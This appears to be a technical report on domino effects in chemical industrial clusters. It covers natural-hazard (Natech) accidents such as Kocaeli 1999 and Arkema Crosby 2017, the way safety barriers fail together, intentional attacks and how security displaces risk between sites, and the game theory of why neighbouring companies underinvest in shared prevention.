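| 40% of g | 4% | 11% |
| 60% of g | 13% | 24% |

Researchers fitted these curves to records of damage from past earthquakes. How full the tank is matters much more than it does in a fire. Salzano and Cozzani report that nearly full, unanchored tanks have the lowest threshold for a large release. A fuller tank has more liquid pushing against its wall as the ground moves, and without anchors its base can lift.

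Nearly empty tanks are in more danger in a flood because they can float. A 5,000 m³ tank in 2 metres of water can lift off its base if it holds less than about 2 metres of petrol. Necci reports that displaced equipment and the resulting broken connections are among the main causes of releases in floods.

### Units that fail together

Suppose an earthquake with a ground acceleration of 40% of g happens once in 1,000 years, and two companies each have one anchored tank nearby. Each tank has a 4% chance of damage in such an earthquake, so each is damaged this way once in 25,000 years. If the earthquake damages each tank independently, it damages both 0.16% of the time, or once in 625,000 years. Multiplying the two yearly frequencies instead would give once in 625 million years, which is 1,000 times too rare.

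With ten such tanks in the area, the chance that at least two fail in the same earthquake is about 6%, which corresponds to about once in 17,000 years. The distance between the tanks doesn't affect this result as long as the ground shakes equally hard under all of them.

The fifth step of the method assumes that failures are independent at a given intensity. This is doubtful for tanks of the same design, built on the same soil by the same contractor. If they share a hidden weakness, they are more likely to fail together. In the extreme case, the two tanks always fail together, and the joint frequency is once in 25,000 years instead of once in 625,000. Fragility curves describe one tank at a time, so they cannot be used to determine the actual joint frequency.

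### Kocaeli, 1999

On 17 August 1999, an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 struck one of the most industrialised regions of Turkey and killed about 17,500 people. Necci cites a count of more than 21 Natech accidents, eight of which had off-site consequences. *The natech events during the 17 August 1999 Kocaeli earthquake* (Girgin, 2011) describes the two most serious, at plants on opposite shores of the Bay of Izmit.

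Three fires started at once at the TUPRAS refinery on the northern shore. Chemicals fell from shelves in a warehouse and ignited. A 115-metre stack collapsed onto a furnace and a pipe rack, breaking 63 pipes. The floating roofs of four naphtha tanks in the tank farm bounced against the walls, and the sparks set the tanks alight.

At the AKSA acrylic fibre plant on the southern shore, the earthquake damaged three tanks and released about 6,500 tonnes of acrylonitrile, a toxic and highly flammable liquid. The acrylonitrile didn't catch fire, but it made workers and residents ill. Neither plant's accident caused the other's, and no safety distance between them would have helped.

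A domino effect did follow inside the refinery. After about seven hours, firefighters had put out the fires in two of the four tanks and had the other two under control. Then a flange at the bottom of one tank failed, probably because of the heat and the earthquake damage, and burning naphtha poured out. The fire spread through an open ditch and destroyed two more tanks. These last two tank fires were therefore secondary events, unlike the first four, which had a common cause. The fire did not reach the ammonia tanks at the fertiliser plant next door.

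The earthquake had also cut the refinery's electricity and destroyed the pipelines that brought its water from a lake. Firefighters had to rely on water stored on site, and some of it had sloshed out of the uncovered tanks. They gave up after 16 hours. By the time the last fire went out on the fifth day, foreign teams had arrived to help.

AKSA had an emergency generator, but it stood close to the leaking tanks and wasn't explosion-proof, so nobody could start it safely in the vapour. Nearby fire brigades sent foam and pumps but stayed away because they had no suitable masks or suits. Both accidents also forced evacuations that interrupted the search for earthquake survivors.

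These problems were typical of the 19 industrial facilities that researchers visited after the earthquake, all of which had lost electricity, water or water pressure, and staff. A site's plan to use a neighbour's pumps when its own failed would have been little use if the neighbour had lost power too.

The refinery had some warning. A 1976 study estimated that a magnitude 7.5 earthquake would happen near Izmit once in 125 years. The study assumed the new tanks would last 50 years and expected a maximum magnitude of 6.5 to 7.0, but its own figures implied about a one in three chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in those 50 years.

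### Why safety barriers fail together

A natural hazard can disable several barriers at once, so an analyst can't simply multiply their usual chances of failure. Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani (2022), in *The Role of Safety Barrier Performance Depletion*, adjust the barrier figures for the natural hazard before using them. If the effect on a barrier is obvious, they treat it as either working or lost. If it is uncertain, they use a factor φ, the probability that the hazard itself disables the barrier:

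new probability of failure on demand = p + φ(1 − p), for a system that has to switch on

new effectiveness = (1 − φ) × old effectiveness, for a passive barrier such as fireproofing.

Here p is the usual probability of failure on demand. For complex systems, the method uses a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could disable the whole system, and treats as failed every component that the hazard would reach.

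In their case study, a flood 2 metres deep, expected once in 500 years, damages a petrol tank and the petrol ignites. The resulting pool fire has a frequency of about once in 1,350 years, more than 70 times the Purple Book's frequency for an ordinary tank losing all its contents. The fire threatens a second petrol tank and a vessel of ammonia.

| Barrier | Measure | Normal value | During the flood |
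|---|---|---|---|
| Foam and water system | Failure on demand | 0.5% | 100% |
| Water deluge | Failure on demand | 4.3% | 100% |
| Fireproof coating | Effectiveness | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Emergency teams | Failure on demand | 10% | 10% |

The ammonia vessel has a coating and a deluge system. Normally the chance that neither protects it is about 1 in 23,000, but in the flood it is 15%, roughly 3,500 times as high. Natural hazards can therefore start domino chains more easily than ordinary accidents, even if the fires are no hotter. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti say that domino effects are more frequent in Natech accidents and that emergency teams may be busy rescuing the public.

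The unchanged figure for emergency teams looks too optimistic. After Kocaeli, it is hard to believe that crews would be as reliable in a 2-metre flood as on a dry day. Misuri and colleagues have no general method for adjusting the figure and recommend studying each site separately.

The 15% reduction for fireproofing is uncertain too. *Assessment of safety barrier performance in Natech scenarios* (Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani, 2020) derived it from a survey of more than 40 experts because there was so little data. Mines ParisTech's *Performance of safety barriers facing NATECH accidents* criticises the usual reliance on expert judgement for ignoring the magnitude of the hazard. A coating that survives half a metre of still water may not survive 2 metres of fast water carrying debris.

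### Arkema, Crosby, 2017

In Crosby, Texas, the chemical company Arkema's American subsidiary stored organic peroxides, which decompose and burn if they get too warm. Some needed constant refrigeration. The plant had spare refrigeration units, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen for cooling, and refrigerated trailers as a last resort.

Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Arkema's Crosby site to a depth of more than 1.5 metres in August 2017. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018) describes how one layer of protection failed after another. The water reached the main transformers, and the whole site lost power. The generators started automatically, but workers had to switch them off as the water rose. The generators stood about 60 centimetres above the ground, and AIHA's *Lessons from Fires at Arkema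 in Houston* (2018) gives the depth of the water near them as more than 90 centimetres. The flood also covered the nitrogen piping.

Workers moved the peroxides into nine trailers and got six of them to higher ground. The other three were stuck in floodwater that threatened their fuel tanks, and all three lost refrigeration and burned. The authorities deliberately burned the six on higher ground, which had not caught fire, to end the evacuation. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents had to stay away for a week.

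Arkema had assessed the loss of power in 2013. The assessors expected power to fail several times in ten years, then credited the backups with four levels of risk reduction: two for the generators, one for the nitrogen and one for moving the peroxides. With these, they judged the risk tolerable.

If each level cuts the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten, the backups together cut it by a factor of 10,000. With one power failure every two years, the peroxides would then overheat once in 20,000 years. But the backups give no protection against a flood that disables all of them. Even if such a flood happens only once in 5,000 years, it would cause four times as many accidents as ordinary power failures. Adding a fifth backup at the same height would not reduce the accidents caused by flooding.

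Under Arkema's own rules, an assessment could not count any safeguard that the initial event could disable. The assessment did not mention flooding, so nobody applied the rule to flooding. A 2007 flood map had placed the whole site in a flood plain, and the company's insurer pointed this out in 2016. The CSB found that most of the staff still appeared unaware of it.

### Priolo: a shared water supply without a natural hazard

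The 2006 pipe-rack fire at Priolo in Sicily exhausted the firefighting water line without any earthquake or flood. Larsen and colleagues report that the fire also injured several people.

A shared supply can fail in this way even if nothing damages it. Suppose a water main delivers 1,000 m³ an hour, company A needs 700 for its worst fire, and company B needs 600 for its own. Each plan works on its own, so an inspector who checks them separately will approve both. If both sites burn at the same time, they need 1,300 m³ an hour, and some tanks go without cooling.

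A larger main would fix this shortage, but one broken pipe would still leave both companies without water. A second main on a different route, with its own pumps, would help with both problems. Somebody would have to pay for it and maintain it. Larsen and colleagues advise inspectors to look closely at who owns and manages such shared utilities.

### How often natural hazards cause accidents

Marrazzo and Ricchiuti estimate that EU countries have had about one major Natech accident a year since 1985, which would be around 5% of recent major accidents. They also mention at least 27 smaller events in Italy over the past 20 years. An older study that Necci cites found that natural events contributed to between 1% and 5% of accidents at fixed installations. Most of these events were atmospheric, and lightning alone accounted for a third.

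The figures depend heavily on what counts as an accident. Necci also cites a study that found about 650 Natech events a year in the United States, a number that is high mainly because the American database includes many small releases. A yearly average doesn't show how the accidents cluster. One earthquake caused all the Kocaeli accidents in a single night, a total that would take more than two decades to reach at one a year.

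In the 2014 worldwide survey, natural hazards were a cause of 6.1% of domino accidents, or about 20 of 330. This is slightly above their 1% to 5% share of accidents in general. The difference is consistent with Natech accidents spreading more easily, but it is weak evidence because the figures come from different collections of accidents.

### Climate change

The European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) lists climate change among the new challenges for industrial safety because natural events are expected to become more intense and frequent. Its response is mainly to share knowledge and good practice, and it does not propose a new duty to assess several sites for the same flood.

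Marrazzo and Ricchiuti also expect more Natech accidents, and warn that some hazards may appear in places that have never had them. They acknowledge that the Italian criteria for domino groups do not yet cover natural hazards. Two establishments several kilometres apart on the same river can therefore fall outside any group, even if one flood would disable both.

If floods became twice as frequent in the two-site example, expected deaths would rise by 10%, from 0.002 to 0.0022 a year. Accidents that kill 20 people would become twice as frequent, at an average of one every 50,000 years.

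Assessments based on old flood records may already be out of date. CSB notes that the water gauge nearest the Crosby plant had recorded three "100-year" floods since 1994. If such floods happened once a century on average, the chance of two more by 2017 after the first would be about 2%. This calculation excludes the first flood because it probably determined where the count starts. The result is a good reason to distrust the "100-year" label, but it doesn't prove that the climate is responsible, since building and paving also increase flooding.

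### Which remedies work against which kind of failure

| Measure | Against an accident that spreads | Against a shared earthquake or flood |
|---|---|---|
| More distance between sites | Works well against heat and blast | No use unless it takes one site out of the hazard area |
| Fireproofing | Protects the next tank | Does not prevent the first release, but can stop a later fire from spreading |
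| Anchoring tanks | Little use | Helps against shaking and floating |
| Raising generators and pumps | Little use | Works until the water rises above them |
| Separate water and power for each site | Helps if the accident damages one supply | Helps only if the same hazard cannot disable both |

For Crosby, the CSB suggests raising the cold stores, their electrical systems and the generators, or moving the trailers to high ground before a storm arrives. What happened to the nine trailers supports the second suggestion. The TUPRAS refinery increased its firefighting water capacity fivefold and began planning for four fires at once. Both refinery measures would also help against an ordinary domino effect, because they don't depend on how the fires started.

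Some measures that protect against one hazard increase the danger from another. The earthquake broke AKSA's underground water pipes, so the company rebuilt them above ground, where a fire or explosion can damage them more easily. Keeping a tank nearly empty makes it safer in an earthquake but more likely to float in a flood. An operator who faces both hazards would do better to anchor the tank.

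## Deliberate attacks and what they change in the assessment

Arson, sabotage and terrorism can also start an accident chain. Engineers call this an intentional domino effect. Heat, blast and fragments behave as they would after an accident, so the escalation models still apply. But an attacker can choose a primary event that makes the outcome worse. Research on this is limited. Of the 139 journal papers on domino effects that Chen and colleagues classified, only seven deal with security.

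### What a chosen primary event changes

The generic failure frequencies in a quantitative risk assessment are a poor guide to whether anyone wants to attack a site. A tank assigned a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing its contents keeps that figure even during a campaign of sabotage.

Where an accident starts also doesn't depend on what would follow. Suppose a fire at one of a cluster's ten tanks would spread half the time, and a fire at any of the others one time in twenty. A fire at a random tank then has about a 10% chance of spreading. That average is about right only for an attacker who knows nothing about the site, since a fire set by one who knew it well could have a 50% chance. Chen and colleagues warn that adversaries can deliberately pick installations that are likely to start a domino effect.

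An attack, like an earthquake, can damage several units at once, so analysts can't simply multiply the units' separate failure frequencies. Chen and colleagues consider intentional domino effects much rarer than accidental ones, but potentially more severe because of this simultaneous damage.

An attacker may also disable safety barriers first. A flood can disable barriers too, but only those it happens to reach.

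### How often attacks happen

Sabotage caused only two of the 330 domino accidents in the 2014 worldwide survey, or 0.6%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%. Renaudin (2016), in *Outils d'analyse de la sûreté industrielle*, cites a higher figure for France, where malicious acts caused 4% of accidents at sites under environmental licensing rules between 1992 and 2015. That figure covers all accidents, whether or not they spread, and includes theft and deliberate pollution as malicious acts. Neither percentage gives the chance of an attack today, because the threat changes with politics.

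The European Commission's 2025 report on the Seveso Directive names security risks linked to Russia's war against Ukraine and to "hostile hybrid activities", meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. The report does not count these attacks or break down its 2019 to 2022 accident statistics by cause, so readers cannot tell whether any of the accidents were deliberate. The Commission calls the link between safety, security and climate adaptation a high priority for 2025 to 2029, but its main response is to share good practice, as it is for natural hazards.

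### The two attacks in France in 2015

On 26 June 2015, a terrorist attack hit a lower-tier Air Products plant at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier that produced industrial gases. On 14 July, someone deliberately set fire to two hydrocarbon tanks at LyondellBasell's upper-tier petrochemical site at Berre-l'Étang. The government's response, Ministère de l'Écologie's *Instruction du Gouvernement du 30 juillet 2015* (2015), does not mention any spread to a neighbouring establishment in either case. But the second attack involved two primary events at one site on the same day, which an ordinary risk assessment would treat as an extraordinary coincidence.

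Four ministers signed the instruction, which ordered an inspection of every Seveso establishment by the end of the year, security exercises, and audits of selected sites. The two attacks had also shown weaknesses in how the state warned other operators. Prefects, who represent the state in each département, now had to make sure they could reach every Seveso operator at any time, and regional offices had to keep a directory of contacts.

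Inspectors made 1,170 security checks in the second half of 2015, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire's *Actions du gouvernement en réponse aux évènements de juillet 2015* (2018). They visited 608 establishments in 2016 and 87 in 2017, concentrating on sites with earlier weaknesses and sites new to the Seveso rules. The authorities issued 17 formal notices in those two years. By the end of 2017 inspectors had covered every French Seveso establishment, and operators had corrected all the breaches found in 2015 and 2016.

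These figures show that operators complied with existing rules. They are weaker evidence that attacks became harder. In 2018 the ministry extended the checks, starting in three pilot regions, to some hazardous sites that fall outside the Seveso rules but where domino effects can also start.

### How protecting one site can endanger its neighbour

If company A prevents fires on its own site, fewer fires spread to company B. Better security at A can instead increase the risk to B, because an attacker who finds A well protected may choose B.

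In an invented example, an attacker is equally likely to choose site A or site B and succeeds 40% of the time at either. A then improves its security, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%, and the attacker now chooses B four times out of five. The table gives the chance of a successful attack on each site, assuming that someone attacks one of them.

| | Neither site protected | Only A protected | Both protected |
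|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack on A | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Successful attack on B | 20% | 32% | 5% |
| Successful attack on either | 40% | 34% | 10% |

A's security spending has cut A's risk by 18 percentage points but raised B's by 12. An assessment of A alone would therefore show three times the benefit that the area as a whole receives.

Domino effects return part of the displaced risk to A. If half of all successful attacks spread to the other site, A's total chance of damage falls from 30% to 18%, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 20% to 2% without domino effects. B's chance rises only from 30% to 33%, because fewer accidents now spread to it from A. If more than two-thirds of successful attacks spread, A's security improvements would make B safer too.

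Chen, Reniers and Khakzad (2020), in *Cost-benefit management of intentional domino effects in chemical industrial areas*, point out that strategic adversaries can adapt their tactics to protection measures. This makes displacement plausible, but there are far too few recorded cases of sabotage to measure how large the effect is. Displacement also depends on the attacker's motive. Someone with a grudge against A may not care about B, and someone who gives up when A is too difficult does B no harm.

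Some security measures, such as a joint patrol or a shared warning system, help both companies because they protect A without making B look easier to attack. *Managing domino effect-related security of industrial areas* (Reniers, Dullaert and colleagues, 2007) proposes treating neighbouring companies as a single area for security, and describes software for improving protection across the cluster. After 2015, operators in some French industrial areas pooled part of their security resources and communicated better with each other, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire. Such arrangements still depend on each company's willingness to pay for protection that partly benefits others.

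### Informing neighbours without helping attackers

The Seveso Directive requires certain information about every establishment to be permanently available to the public, including its activity and dangerous substances. For upper-tier establishments, it also includes a summary of the accident hazards and relevant parts of the emergency plan. According to the European Commission, the information was available for 96% of EU establishments between 2019 and 2022.

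Some of this information could also help an attacker. A deputy in the French Assemblée nationale complained that published risk prevention plans could serve as a manual for terrorists. Hermann and Neuser (2004), in *Sicherung von Industrieanlagen gegen Eingriffe Unbefugter*, argue more narrowly that if everything about a site's protection against intruders were public, intruders could systematically get round it. But residents need to know how to react to an accident, and a neighbouring company cannot prepare for a hazard it doesn't know about.

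French policy has shifted more than once. The government issued rules on sensitive information in 2017 in response to the 2015 attacks. After the Lubrizol fire in Rouen, the commission that oversees access to official documents gave an opinion that supplemented those rules, and inspection reports began to appear online in early 2022, according to Herbaux (2022), in *Les informations sensibles*. Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Instruction du Gouvernement du 12 septembre 2023* (2023) replaced the 2017 rules and sorts information into three classes:

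- information that authorities can publish widely
- information that they provide only on written request
- information that they do not give to the public.

The instruction asks operators to organise their documents in the same way, with a main text for everyone and a separate annex for each of the other two classes. As an exception, the authorities can share sensitive details with residents who need them to protect their homes or design new ones, under an agreement that sets the conditions.

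The environmental association Notre affaire à tous asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the instruction. The court refused (Conseil d'État, 2025). It accepted that authorities may treat information about the greatest danger a site could pose differently from information about its exact state on a given day. But it held that the lists in the instruction are only examples, and that authorities must still weigh each request individually.

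Other countries use similar compromises. Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, has operators divide their hazard assessments into a public and a non-public part. Hermann and Neuser found that in Germany, public safety can limit every public right of access to such information, but that authorities or operators sometimes have to provide other information in place of what they withhold.

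An operator needs detailed accident scenarios, of the kind France withholds from the public, to calculate the chance that a fire next door will reach its tanks. Operators in the same domino group can exchange these scenarios privately under Article 9, but a neighbour outside the Seveso rules, such as the warehouse in Rouen, may receive little more than the public does.

Studies of whole clusters are sensitive too. A ranking of the installations most likely to spread an accident helps operators decide where to put fireproofing, but it could also help an attacker. Keeping the ranking secret reduces that danger but makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the study.

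### Whether to put a probability on an attack

Countries disagree on whether an operator's hazard study has to consider attacks. In France, the Ministère de l'Écologie's *Arrêté du 26 mai 2014 relatif à la prévention des accidents majeurs* (2014) allows operators to leave out malicious acts, as it does meteorites, unless specific rules require otherwise. Operators must still consider domino effects from neighbouring sites, so the study has to cover a fire that spreads from next door even if it leaves out an attack that might start one.

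German operators must treat interference by unauthorised persons as a source of danger. According to DIN's summary of the guideline *Maßnahmen gegen Eingriffe Unbefugter*, they must protect dangerous substances well enough to reasonably rule out serious harm from intentional interference. The Cologne district government's checklist, *Fragenkatalog „Eingriffe Unbefugter“* (2023), recommends a security management system, which operators can combine with their safety management system.

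Analysts also disagree about whether to give the risk a number. Chen and Reniers (2021), in *Economic model for tackling intentional domino effects in a chemical facility*, combine an analysis of the threat with a calculation of costs and benefits. The usual starting point for such a calculation is

expected loss = P(attack) × P(success if attacked) × loss from a successful attack.

They argue that companies have limited budgets and must consider costs. Leaving out the probability does not avoid the problem, because a company that spends nothing on security is acting as if the expected loss were negligible.

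Renaudin, who worked for the gas company Air Liquide, argues that industry has too few cases to estimate how often malicious events occur, and rates them qualitatively instead. More data would solve that problem but would not account for attackers who adapt. If a company improves its protection, attackers may go elsewhere or change their plans, so the earlier estimate of the probability of attack no longer holds. On this view, a single fixed probability is meaningless. Chen, Reniers and Khakzad accept that attackers adapt but still weigh costs against benefits, so adaptation does not by itself rule out calculation.

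Alternatively, planners can start from the consequences of an accident, whatever its cause. In 2015 the French government told prefects to speed up the risk prevention plans around Seveso sites, which can require owners to strengthen their buildings or allow the state to expropriate them. The Ministère de l'Écologie pointed out that these plans help protect residents even if an attack causes the accident, without anyone having to guess the attacker's intentions.

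How well such a plan works depends on which accidents the planners considered. If they assumed that one unit fails at a time, an attack on several could have worse effects than the plan allows for. Planners cannot prepare for every combination of failures in a large cluster, so they have to decide which ones are plausible, and that is already a judgement about likelihood.

A break-even calculation needs less information about the attacker. Suppose a security measure costs €200,000 a year and cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 60% to 20%, and a successful attack would cost €100 million. The measure pays for itself if the yearly probability of an attack is above

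200,000 / (0.4 × 100,000,000) = 0.5%.

The company then only has to judge whether an attack is more or less likely than once in 200 years, or 0.5% a year. If a successful attack would also spread to a neighbour and cause another €400 million of damage, the break-even probability for the two companies together falls to 0.1% a year. If the attack would not spread, but two-thirds of the prevented losses would reappear at the neighbour because attackers go there instead, it rises to 1.5%. The same measure can therefore be worth its cost to the owner but not to the area as a whole, or the reverse.

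## Why neighbouring companies underinvest in shared prevention

A company that prevents fires on its own site also protects the site next door, but normally nobody pays it for that. If a measure costs more than it saves the company itself, the company has no financial reason to buy it, even when the savings on both sites together would cover the price.

### An investment that neither company makes

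Suppose companies A and B each have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance (p) of an accident that starts on their own site. One in five of these accidents spreads to the neighbouring site, so each company also has a 1 in 5,000 annual chance (q) of an accident that started next door. Either kind of accident costs the company €1 billion (L). A second accident in the same year adds no further loss, because the first has already destroyed the plant.

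Prevention costs €1.1 million a year and would stop every accident that starts on the investing company's own site. On average, it would save that company pL, or €1.0 million a year, and its neighbour qL, or €0.2 million a year. The table gives each company's average yearly cost for prevention and accidents together.

| | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither invests | €1.2 million | €1.2 million | €2.4 million |
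| Only A invests | €1.3 million | €1.0 million | €2.3 million |
| Only B invests | €1.0 million | €1.3 million | €2.3 million |
| Both invest | €1.1 million | €1.1 million | €2.2 million |

A is about €0.1 million better off without prevention whatever B does, and the same holds for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither invests and each pays €1.2 million, although each would pay €1.1 million if both invested.

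A single owner of both sites would count the full benefit of €1.2 million and invest. Larsen and colleagues note that several companies now often share industrial sites that one operator used to run. After such a split, each company counts only its own losses.

In this example, companies underinvest only in measures that cost between €1.0 million and €1.2 million a year. They buy cheaper ones anyway, and more expensive ones aren't worth the money. The gap is much wider if the neighbour has more to lose. Suppose a fire at a petrol depot costs the depot only €20 million, but one fire in five destroys a neighbouring plant worth €1 billion. With the same probabilities, prevention saves the depot €20,000 a year and the neighbour €200,000. The depot would therefore spend at most €20,000 a year on prevention that is worth €220,000 to the two companies together.

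The gap also grows with the number of neighbours. If A's accidents could reach ten plants like B, prevention at A would be worth €3.0 million a year to all of them together, and A would still spend no more than €1.0 million.

### When one company's decision depends on the other's

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) describes a second way neighbours can discourage investment. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. An airline therefore gains less safety from screening if the others don't screen.

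The same reasoning works for the two chemical companies. Let c be the yearly cost of prevention, and suppose B does not invest. If A invests, its average cost is

c + qL.

If A does not invest, its average cost is

pL + (1 − p)qL.

The factor (1 − p) is there because an accident from next door adds to A's loss only if A has not already had its own. A is better off investing if the first cost is lower than the second, which simplifies to

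c < p(1 − q)L.

If B does invest, no accident can spread from B to A, and the condition becomes c < pL. This limit is pqL higher than when B does not invest, because an accident at B would then sometimes destroy the plant that A had paid to protect.

If the cost of prevention lies between the two limits, each company invests only if the other does. Both investing and neither investing are then Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own decision. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this with two airlines, using p = 20%, q = 10% and a loss of 1,000, which puts the limits at 180 and 200. If prevention costs 185, each airline's expected cost is 185 when both invest and 280 when neither does.

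Chemical accidents are so rare that this range is very narrow. In the example of A and B, pqL is 0.001 × 0.0002 × €1 billion, or €200.

| Yearly cost of prevention | What each company does | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Below €999,800 | Invests in any case | Both invest |
| €999,800 to €1,000,000 | Invests only if the other does | Both invest |
| €1,000,000 to €1,199,800 | Does not invest | Both invest |
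| Above €1,199,800 | Does not invest | Neither invests |

The third range is about a thousand times as wide as the second. Even with ten unprotected neighbours, the second range would be only about €2,000 wide. *An N-Enterprise investment game under risk of domino accidents* (2020) also finds that low investment becomes more attractive as a cluster grows, and high investment as the possible losses grow. The effect of cluster size is in the same direction as in Kunreuther and Heal's model, but it is negligible when accidents are this rare. Chemical neighbours underinvest mainly because the investing company doesn't count the benefit to the others.

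The remedy depends on which range the cost falls in. In the second range, A will invest if B makes a believable promise to do the same. At a cost of €1.1 million, such a promise would not change A's decision, because A would still be spending €1.1 million to save €1.0 million.

Chen and colleagues describe a Nash equilibrium in such investment games as a win-win strategy for all the companies. That description fits the better of the two equilibria in the second range, but at €1.1 million the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

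Promises can still help with measures that work only if both companies take part. Suppose connecting to a linked alarm costs each company €50,000 a year and, once both are connected, saves each €80,000 a year. Each company then has a reason to connect only if it trusts the other to do the same.

### A council that pays companies to cooperate

Reniers and Soudan (2010), in *A game-theoretical approach for reciprocal security-related prevention investment decisions*, model two neighbouring plants that negotiate over security. They argue that plants hesitate to invest because they get no direct return, and because a company that has invested fully can still suffer a major accident that began at a neighbour that hasn't. Unlike fire prevention, security may also send attackers next door. *An Economic Approach for Domino Effect Management* credits Reniers and Soudan with proposing a Multi-Plant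 Council to encourage the companies in a cluster to cooperate.

Pavlova and Reniers (2011), in *A sequential-move game for enhancing safety and security cooperation within chemical clusters*, work out how such a council could use subsidies. The council moves first and tries to get every company to cooperate at the lowest possible expense. The companies then react to what it offers. As Chen and colleagues set it out, the procedure has five steps:

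1. The council decides whether to encourage cooperation at all.
2. It works out the smallest groups of companies that it would have to pay.
3. It chooses one of these groups and offers the incentives.
4. All the companies decide at the same time whether to cooperate.
5. The council checks the result against its objective.

Paying only some of the companies to invest makes sense if the others then invest without payment, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping. This can happen in the kind of game Pavlova and Reniers consider, which they class as "coordination with assurance". If prevention cost €999,900 in the example above, a subsidy of €101 would persuade A to invest, and B would then invest without one.

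At €1.1 million there is no tipping. A's investment removes the danger to B from next door but barely changes B's incentive to invest, so the council has to pay both companies to get both investments. Each needs slightly more than €100,200 a year to make investing worthwhile whatever the other does.

The companies could provide the money themselves. Suppose each pays €101,000 a year into a fund and gets it back only if it invests. Both would then invest, and each would be almost €100,000 a year better off than if neither had. This works like a fine for not investing. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a fine and a subsidy of the same size have the same effect on the decision, but a fine that works never has to change hands. (In their example with ten airlines, they put the cost above which a fine becomes necessary at 80.9. Their own formula gives 180.9.)

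Even without a council, two companies could sign a contract in which each invests on condition that the other does, and the petrol depot's neighbour could pay for the depot's fire protection. But A and B would each gain only about €100,000 a year from their contract, so it isn't worth signing if lawyers, negotiations and mutual inspections cost more than that.

In a larger cluster, a company can also stay out of the agreement and still benefit from the protection that the others pay for. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could deal with this by having its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. Chemical plants can't do the same, because they can't refuse the heat from a neighbour's fire. But the operator of an industrial park could make prevention a condition for renting land or using the steam supply.

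A council would also need to know every company's costs, accident probabilities and possible losses. Each company would have a reason to exaggerate its costs, since that would bring a larger subsidy. *An Algorithm to Enhance Safety Collaboration Within Chemical Industrial Parks* (Reniers and Pavlova, 2013) restates the procedure with a stepwise plan for improving safety across companies, but the plan does not remove the reason to exaggerate.

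### What neighbouring companies do in practice

*The use of current risk analysis tools*, by Reniers, Dullaert and colleagues, examined the methods that 24 chemical plants in Belgium used to analyse risk. Three of the methods looked suitable for joint use. In a Hazop (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a process section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature were wrong. A what-if analysis is a looser list of questions about possible failures. A risk matrix ranks scenarios by likelihood and severity.

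The same researchers combined the three into a framework called Hazwim, which has a procedure for the analysis and a schedule for organising it. *Developing an external domino accident prevention framework* describes Hazwim and draws on research in the port of Antwerp. Most upper-tier Seveso companies there said they were willing to cooperate more intensively against accidents that start outside their sites.

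That willingness is weaker evidence than it seems. In the worked example, A and B would both gain from more cooperation, so both could honestly tell a researcher that they wanted it, yet neither would invest. Hazwim can help neighbours discover dangers they had overlooked and compare their results, but it does not give A a reason to spend €1.1 million to save €1.0 million. *An external domino effects investment approach to improve cross-plant safety* describes companies as reluctant to invest more than the legal minimum and tending to invest without collaborating, which is closer to the behaviour in the example.

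The most detailed account of actual cooperation comes from the Netherlands, which has six large chemical clusters. For *Safety in (Petro)Chemical Clusters and Stand-Alone Companies* (2020), van Nunen, Swuste and colleagues carried out 67 interviews and sent a questionnaire to inspectors. They found that companies mostly cooperate on what to do after an accident has started. Neighbours share fire departments, emergency plans, alarms and shelters. They seldom analyse risks together, audit each other or cooperate on inspection and maintenance. They also do more to limit the damage from domino effects than to prevent them.

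Self-interest can explain much of this pattern. Suppose a fire crew costs €2 million a year, and a crew large enough for two sites costs €3 million. By sharing equally, each company saves €0.5 million a year, even if it cares nothing about its neighbour's safety. Each can also easily see whether the other has paid. Bom lists savings from joint fire brigades and joint purchasing among the reasons companies collaborate on safety. A shared brigade therefore doesn't show that the companies have solved the problem of A and B.

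Exchanging information is cheaper than investing in shared prevention, and the law requires it within domino groups. Yet Van Nunen and colleagues describe the exchange in the Netherlands as mostly "on paper and superficial". Companies knew little about their neighbours' accident scenarios and paid little or no attention to them when they drew up their own.

Joint safety reports are rarer still. Some countries allow them, but according to Larsen and colleagues very few establishments have written one. A joint report would reveal each company's weak points to the other and could make it harder to tell who is responsible for what. It might avoid some duplicated work, but apparently not enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

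Competition is another obstacle. In the Dutch study, companies with similar processes could see each other as competitors, and those with very different processes could find it hard to see what they would gain from working together. Cooperation was also harder in clusters that had not grown out of a single company.

Bom's list of obstacles includes mistrust, the cost of collaborating, confidentiality and restrictions from parent companies. Bom also interviewed twelve managers of Dutch chemical companies, but the public version of the thesis leaves out their answers because they are confidential.

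Reniers (2011), in *Investigating the factors facilitating (a.o. safety and security) collaboration*, adds two drawbacks, the loss of independence and the fear that know-how shared with a partner will leak to other companies. Reniers takes both from earlier literature on business alliances. The paper's own survey, of chemical companies in the Antwerp and Rotterdam region, had a response rate of about 11%. Of those who answered, 57% worked in logistics, so the survey is better evidence of how companies choose transport partners than of what safety managers think.

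Neighbours that depend on each other have more reason to cooperate. If A buys its steam from B, an accident that stops B's boilers also stops A. Van Nunen and colleagues found that the benefits of cooperation were less clear to companies with few such links. They recommend an overarching body for each cluster, mainly to make sure that someone is responsible for every task. Unlike the council of Pavlova and Reniers, it would not have to pay subsidies.

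### Liability and insurance

If A had to compensate B for every accident that spread from A's site, A would count B's losses as its own. Kunreuther and Heal show that A would then invest whenever

c < (p + q)L.

In the example the limit is €1.2 million, so both companies would buy prevention at €1.1 million, and no council would have to calculate a subsidy.

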